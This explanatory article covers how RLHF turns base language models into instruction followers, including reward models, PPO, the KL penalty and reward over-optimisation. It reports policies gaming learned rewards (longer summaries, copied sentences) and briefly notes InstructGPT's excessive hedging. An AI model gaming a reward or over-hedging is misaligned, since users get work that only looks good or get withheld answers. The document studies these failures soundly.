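# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make language models follow prompts

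## Why a language model does not simply do what a prompt says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare texts the model has written, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model until its outputs earn higher predicted scores. RLHF is best known for making models do what a user asks in a prompt, the text the user gives the model. Large language models could translate, summarise and answer questions before anyone applied RLHF to them, but they need special training to follow prompts because of what their original training rewards.

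### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens at each step (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021, *Calibrate Before Use*). Developers train such a model on a very large body of existing text, mostly web pages and books. Wherever the model gives too little probability to the token that actually came next, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise that probability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

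A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to a base model afterwards, including RLHF.

To produce text, a program picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy generation, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches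 zero, sampling becomes greedy generation. At any ordinary temperature, the same prompt can produce many different outputs, so one output is weak evidence about a model.

### Continuing a prompt and following it

A base model takes a prompt as the opening of a document and outputs a likely continuation. Often this is what the user wanted. If the prompt is an unfinished sentence about the capital of France, the most likely next word is the right answer. But if the prompt is an instruction, a likely continuation may not be the response the user wanted.

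*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard illustration. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained with RLHF, and showed how both models responded to a prompt in French asking for a short story, also in French, about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories, about a child who ends up inside a tale of the gods, a young man's adventure with a girl in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT returned a story in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine and comes out in an ancient city.

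GPT-3's output fails as a response, but it is quite a good prediction. A web page that contains a one-sentence request for a story may well be a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. The same thing happened in an English example from OpenAI, which teaching slides from Linköping University reproduce. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 continued with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

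These examples show what can happen but not how often. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, although they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 the bare request without the extra text that experienced users added. In another of their examples, they asked GPT-3 what a certain list does in a short piece of Python code, and it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question were in an exam paper. The researchers report that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, and the answer they printed from InstructGPT was not quite correct. GPT-3 had much of the ability it needed, but a plain request did not reliably get it to use that ability.

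### Few-shot prompts as a workaround

Users of GPT-3 learned to write prompts as documents whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes users as having "coaxed" the model with carefully engineered text. Ouyang and colleagues give realistic examples. To get names for a baby boy, a user would type a heading and a numbered list with Alfred and Theo filled in, then stop after the number three. To get a simple summary, a user would write that a second-grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with a line introducing the parent's plain rewording. Users of the early InstructGPT models could just ask for a summary for a second-grade student.

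Few-shot prompting is the more systematic version of this craft. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defined and tested it. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by one unfinished case for the model to complete. The prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent zero-shot, 68.0 per cent one-shot and 71.2 per cent few-shot. On most tasks, examples helped larger models more.

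Researchers have studied why examples in a prompt help. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, much as it must infer the topic of a long document to predict the rest of it. On that account, the model uses the examples mainly to identify what sort of document it is continuing.

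Few-shot prompting was erratic, though. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. Changing the order of the four examples raised accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4 per cent, close to the best systems of the time. Accuracy still varied widely with sixteen examples, and could do so in bigger models too. Adding an example sometimes lowered accuracy. On a task of sorting texts into fourteen topics, the average fell from 36.0 per cent with no example to 25.9 per cent with one.

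They traced the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. In the topic task it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. These biases are reasonable for predicting text, where recent and common words do tend to recur, but they have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable. The researchers could correct for much of this by measuring the model's bias on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and adjusting for it, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But this kind of correction suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, and most of what people wanted from GPT-3 was open-ended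 writing.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) reports the same sensitivity to order across all 24 arrangements of four examples, and finds that using a larger model only sometimes reduces it. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of the examples' order from the effect of which examples are chosen. Sensitivity to order matters less than it did, at least on simple tasks. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, was given no examples and came close to the accuracy of classifiers trained for the task. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its base training as well as its post-training, so one cannot credit the change to RLHF alone.

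A long enough prompt could also turn a base model into something like an assistant. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. When they put this text before a user's request, their base models replied as the assistant. The models often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. Without the text, the models were so unlikely to keep to a dialogue format that the researchers left the unprompted models out of the comparison.

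Askell and colleagues nevertheless expected prompting to have limits. The prompt takes up space in the context window that the user may need, and it lowered the performance of smaller models, apparently by confusing them. They worried more that a prompted model can only imitate kinds of text that occur in its training data. It may write what an honest and capable person would write, and so falsely imply that it can book a flight.

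### The objective as the source of the trouble

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from such failures that the language-modelling objective itself is "misaligned", because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely". A model is misaligned in this sense when what developers train it to do, or what it is disposed to do as a result, differs from what its users or developers intend. The model need not have aims of its own or resist anyone. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely and effectively doing a task for a user.

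If the objective is at fault, a model that predicts text better is not necessarily a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by claiming that making models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. Measurements by Askell and colleagues give this some support. When they had base models continue snippets of web text, larger models produced steadily more toxic continuations, as scored by an automatic detector. Larger models presumably match the tone of the surrounding text more faithfully, even when it is toxic.

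The word "misaligned" can overstate the problem, however. The same researchers got helpful and mostly harmless behaviour out of base models with a prompt alone, and larger models responded to that prompt better. Next-token training therefore leaves a model able to behave as wanted, but it doesn't make that behaviour the default, because a helpful answer is only one of many plausible continuations of a request on the web. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) expresses a related hope that a truly helpful model, given a request without examples, would do as well as an unaligned model does with them.

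### Helpful, honest and harmless

The usual standard for judging whether a model does what people intend comes from Askell and colleagues, who counted an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and redirects an ill-informed request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information, does not misrepresent its own abilities, and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

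"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" uses the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are simple and memorable, but it acknowledges that all three are partly subjective and that they conflict. An honest answer can hurt the person who receives it, and helping one person can harm another. Since people want different things, no system can be fully aligned with any two people at once. The developer has to decide what the model should do in these cases.

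Ouyang and colleagues adapted the standard for raters, the people who compare or score outputs. They replaced honesty with truthfulness, meaning whether statements about the world are correct, because nobody can check a model's statements against what it "believes". They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. In practice, then, the training served the intentions of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

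### The remedy in outline

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. First, raters wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still next-token prediction, but on a small set of human-written answers instead of text from the web. Second, raters ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an output and expresses this as a single score. Third, the fine-tuned model answered more prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Strictly, only the second and third stages are RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the resulting outputs to GPT-3's, even when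 GPT-3 was given the best few-shot prompt from a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour searching for one. The method reached the public in November 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in the same way apart from slight differences in data collection.

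## What a human preference is, and how it becomes a score

People can often recognise a good output that they could not produce or specify in advance. Someone may know at once which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either joke or define what makes one funny. RLHF relies on this ability, because raters only have to choose between outputs.

### Learning a backflip from short clips

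Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system in training is doing. Points can serve as the reward in a video game, but many tasks have nothing like points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. If a programmer writes a simple formula for such a task, the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. A person can demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to demonstrate movements for a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. A person could also score everything the robot does, but that could mean watching hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

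The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The network learned to assign rewards consistent with these choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the robot's movements to earn more of the predicted reward. The person then compared new clips as the robot improved. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, one such robot, called Hopper, could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

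The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, so we can learn little about ordinary raters from this result. In most of their other experiments, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then spent three to five seconds on each comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

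### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters. Raters read an excerpt from a book and four short continuations, then picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. About 5,000 choices were enough for each task. Raters then preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for description. They also preferred the happy continuations in 77 per cent of cases to those of a model trained on the scores of a program that detects positive product reviews, so the human choices were a better guide to what people meant by "happy" than this ready-made automatic measure.

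An earlier version of the project asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10. Careful raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved. If most scores fell on 7 or 8, a careless rater could also give those scores to everything without being noticed. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. A comparison contains less information than two accurate scores, but it does not require raters to share a scale.

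Results were worse for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Raters nevertheless preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better than the models' summaries.

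The researchers did not conclude that their model wrote better than people. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction against copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. A rater in a hurry can also recognise copied text much faster than they can check that a paraphrase is faithful. Either way, the model had learned what the raters rewarded, which differed from what the researchers meant by a good summary.

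Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close this gap by managing the raters more closely. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback on their work. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which made quality easier to check than when comparisons fed into training continuously. Raters agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons between two summaries, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. In the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, people chose the best of four outputs, so random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time. Researchers there agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, and agreement involving hired raters ranged from 38 to 46 per cent.

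The new data consisted of 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues tested their models by measuring how often raters preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate posters' summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, their 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had not been trained on any. Few Reddit users are professional editors, so these win rates do not show that the model could summarise as well as a professional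 editor.

### Why demonstrations were not enough

Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why imitating examples falls short. Next-token training treats inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym alike, as departures from the example. It also teaches the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. During training the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, where an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike any it has learned from. Comparisons partly avoid these problems because people judge complete outputs that a model has written.

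Their experiment does not show that comparisons are the better use of a rater's time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have raters spend as long writing excellent summaries, so they trained their supervised models to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. Some of the advantage of human feedback may therefore have come from better data. The researchers expected comparisons to be most useful for tasks where writing a good example takes a lot of skill or time.

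The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) makes a different case for feedback in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He argues that imitation can teach a model to assert things it does not know, and credits the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose an example answer states where some obscure scientist was born. If the base model already knows this, the example teaches it to answer from its knowledge. If it doesn't, the model may just memorise the birthplace, which does no harm but helps with no other question. Or it may learn to give confident, specific answers to such questions even when it does not know the answer. Developers cannot leave out the questions that a model cannot answer, because they do not know what it knows.

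When the model gets feedback on its own answers, an invented answer should receive a low score because it is usually wrong. Over many questions, the model should learn to answer from its knowledge or abstain. Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes produces it, so the model may first need some examples of abstaining. More generally, he notes that demonstrations only show a model right answers, while scoring can also identify its wrong ones, which in formal learning theory makes the learner much more powerful.

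Goldberg presents an argument but no experiment. He counts any method that scores a model's own outputs as reinforcement learning, so his argument supports feedback in general, not comparisons in particular. He also assumes that whoever gives the scores can detect an invented answer, which raters sometimes cannot. One reader objected in the comments that, in InstructGPT's published results, the supervised model invented facts less often than the models trained with RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest models. Goldberg identifies a real risk in imitation, but this exchange does not settle how much RLHF reduces it.

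### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. They replace the last layer, which computes probabilities for the next token, with one that computes a single number, the output's score r. Raters choose between outputs rather than scoring them, so researchers have to infer the scores from those choices during training.

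A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 provides the link. It gives every option a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

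Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when its predictions are bad. For one comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(preferred output over rejected output)

Suppose the reward model scores output A at 1.2 and output B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 per cent. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to widen the gap between the scores in the first case and narrow it in the second. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the output the rater rejected. It is therefore larger after a wrong prediction, with a factor of 0.69 if the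 rater prefers B and 0.31 if the rater prefers A.

If 69 out of 100 raters prefer A, these pushes cancel out and the gap stays at 0.8. The reward model then predicts the raters' choices as well as it can. Its average loss is still about 0.62, because the loss could reach zero only if the raters never disagreed.

Only the difference between two scores affects the model's predictions. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries scored zero on average. Because each output gets a single score, the model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A scores 1.6 higher than C, and the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 83 per cent of the time. The model cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to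 C, and C to A.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned anything about the content of summaries. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person did something, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time, so its scores evidently depended on more than fluency.

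### How InstructGPT's raters worked

Ouyang and colleagues needed scores for a wider range of tasks than summarization, including stories, advice, classifications and anything else that OpenAI's customers requested. They selected about 40 contractors, partly by how well the candidates agreed with researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 training prompts. Ranking is efficient because a rater reads the prompt once and produces six pairwise comparisons from four outputs, or 36 from nine.

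These pairs overlap, since each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new comparisons. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, each calculated as in the example above. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the outputs of a model with 175 billion, because a larger one would have used more computing power and could have been unstable in training.

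The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same companies but without the screening test, agreed on 77.3 per cent. Random choices between two outputs would agree half the time, so the raters' judgements had much in common but often differed.

To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of the raters it was trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by the raters they were trained on and 69.6 per cent of choices by the others. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned applied to other raters, at least to those OpenAI had hired and instructed in the same way.

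Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any reward model can be, so an accuracy of about 70 per cent is better than it sounds. The limit depends on how the disagreement is distributed across comparisons. With an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent, a model that makes one prediction for all raters could be right at most 72.6 per cent of the time if raters were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. If every comparison split them in the same proportion, about 84 to 16, the maximum would be 84 per cent. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so for most of their data we cannot tell which comparisons were contentious.

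### What a choice expresses

Preference data records which output a rater chose but not why. The choice might reflect what the rater likes, what the author of the prompt wanted, or what the instructions told the rater to reward. The reward model cannot distinguish these reasons, because all three affect the data in the same way.

Raters' preferences reflect their working habits as well as a taste for familiar or long text. If some raters for Ziegler and colleagues did use copying as a quick test of accuracy, the model learned to copy because copying made their work easier. As Ziegler and colleagues warned, having the same pool of raters evaluate the finished model cannot expose such a problem, because a model that has learned the raters' shortcuts will do well with them.

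Raters usually judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and raters had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and they marked about 8 per cent of the prompts for the reward model as ambiguous. One of the paper's example prompts is just "start with where". Even with a clear prompt, raters can't tell where the output will appear or who will read it. And if a customer wants text that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, following the customer's wishes may not be good for the site's visitors.

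The instructions given to raters can override both the raters' own taste and the wishes of the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward "epistemic humility", and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. A customer who asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin probably wants to hear that the pumpkin will explode. When they asked InstructGPT this question, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities.

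A programming error at OpenAI showed how precisely a reward model can learn an instruction given to raters. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters never to choose sexually explicit continuations, however happy the text was. During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the language model was still being trained to write natural language. It quickly learned to continue any opening, however innocent, with sexually explicit text.

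High agreement between raters does not show which of these things the data reflects. Raters may agree because they have similar tastes, because the customer's wish is obvious, or because they have studied the same instructions. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained raters to match it. Agreement between those raters and the researchers shows that the instructions worked, but Reddit readers might want different summaries.

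### One score for raters who disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and more data can average it out. But people also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as a case of hidden context, meaning any information that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model does not receive. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but the instructions are also hidden context if developers combine data from raters who worked under different ones.

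They illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to afford college.

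Suppose 80 per cent of customers are rich and get no benefit from a paragraph about the grant, while the other 20 per cent get a benefit of 10. A paragraph about campus life gives everyone a benefit of 1. The grant paragraph is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the campus paragraph. But each comparison records only which paragraph a customer prefers, not how much it matters to them. Campus life wins 80 per cent of comparisons, which gives it a lead in score of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model would learn the same lead if every customer were a little unsure and chose campus life four times out of five.

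Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any output. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case, and a given reward model may rank outputs differently.

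The Borda count can rank outputs in an order that most raters would reject. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats B and C each 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C, A would have come first, so the ranking of A and B depends partly on which other outputs the developer chose to compare.

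Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the same example, if the 60 raters who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who care how a chatbot treats some subject might.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters who belong to it, or training models that can adapt to different groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose changing the reward model. Their version estimates a range of possible scores for each output, and a wide range suggests that hidden context may have influenced the raters' choices. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, which combined choices made under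 two sets of instructions, one rewarding helpful answers and the other rewarding refusals of harmful requests. The method detected that the two conflicted without being told which instructions applied to which choice. When the researchers favoured outputs whose low estimates were still acceptable, the reward model was much less likely to prefer a harmful answer when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each output, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the unfavourable estimates.

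## How the model is trained to score well without drifting too far

The reward model's scores predict which answers raters would choose, and these predictions become less reliable as the language model's answers become less like the ones raters compared. Reinforcement learning therefore has to raise the scores without letting the language model move too far from its starting point.

### One training step

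Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". In InstructGPT, it started as the supervised model from the first stage. A frozen copy of that model, called the "reference model", was kept for comparison.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage. At each step, the program draws a prompt at random and the policy samples an answer one token at a time. The reward model, rather than human raters, then gives the whole answer a single score, such as 1.2.

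The program then uses that score to update the policy's parameters. It raises the probability of the tokens the policy produced if the answer did better than expected, and lowers it if the answer did worse. It uses this method because the policy drew each token at random, so the program cannot trace the score back through the answer the way next-token training traces an error. Another network, the value model, provides the expectation by predicting the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. If the value model predicted 0.5 and the answer received 1.2, the difference of 0.7 is called the advantage, and the update makes those tokens more probable. If the answer had received 0.1, the advantage would be −0.4, and the update would make them less probable.

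A batch of answers is a small, noisy sample, so a large adjustment based on it can damage the policy, which then produces worse answers to learn from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, keeps each adjustment small. Once a token's probability differs by a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, from what it was when the policy generated the answer, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. For example, a token's probability can rise from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent before the policy has to generate new answers.

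PPO measures each change to the policy relative to a recent version, so many small changes can still move the policy far from the reference model. The training objective needs a separate term to limit that distance.

### The InstructGPT objective

The policy's parameters should make the following quantity as large as possible:

objective = average over sampled answers of ( r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) + γ × average over pretraining text of ln π(text)

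Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives y probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability π_ref(y|x). The developers choose β and γ, which set the strength of the two added terms.

The term with β is the KL penalty. If the policy gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty is 0.69β. At ten times the probability, it is 2.30β. If the policy gives an answer a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty becomes a bonus. But the average penalty over the policy's own answers is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability.

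According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single answer to each prompt, which the reward alone would favour, and keeps the policy close to the kinds of text on which the reward model was trained. The second effect matters because reward models have flaws that a policy can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for instance, was biased towards long summaries. When raters had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6 per cent of the time. A policy trained hard against this model could raise its score by writing longer summaries.

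The γ term mixes in ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's original training data. This is meant to preserve abilities that the customers' prompts rarely require.

### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, it is possible to work out exactly which policy would maximise the objective. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all possible answers of

π(y) × ( r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

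The reward r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

−β × sum of π(y) ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) gives every answer a positive weight, but these weights do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, produces a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by the sum of the results, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π and π* are identical, so π* is the ideal policy.

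Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.98 gives the probabilities in the fourth column of the table. The last column shows the result with a weaker penalty.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal probability, β = 1 | Ideal probability, β = 0.25 |
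|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

With β = 1, always giving the third answer would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged reference model would score 0.40, and the ideal policy would score 0.68. The weaker penalty makes giving the third answer almost every time worthwhile, so the objective can magnify small preferences.

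Real training only approximates this solution because the program samples a few answers rather than evaluating every possible one. The formula also shows that reinforcement learning reweights what the reference model can already produce. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. In practice, the policy also cannot learn from answers that are so rare it never samples them.

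The formula applies whether or not the rewards are right. In the economic analysis *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats RLHF as this kind of exponential reweighting and argues that it improves outputs when the learned reward matches true quality, but can amplify the reward's errors when it does not. Suppose the third answer in the example only looks impressive, and its true quality is 0 instead of 2. The average learned reward rises from 0.40 under the reference model to 1.02 with β = 1 and 1.96 with β = 0.25. The average true quality rises from 0.20 to 0.27 with β = 1, but drops to 0.04 with β = 0.25.

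### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned score keeps rising but real quality improves at first and then gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced overoptimisation by training a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared the results with Reddit users' own summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences. The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Summaries chosen for their ROUGE score stopped improving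 sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward model.

Measuring the effect precisely takes too many human judgements for most projects. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

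With both methods, the true score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. If d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment, the curves are:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b ln d)

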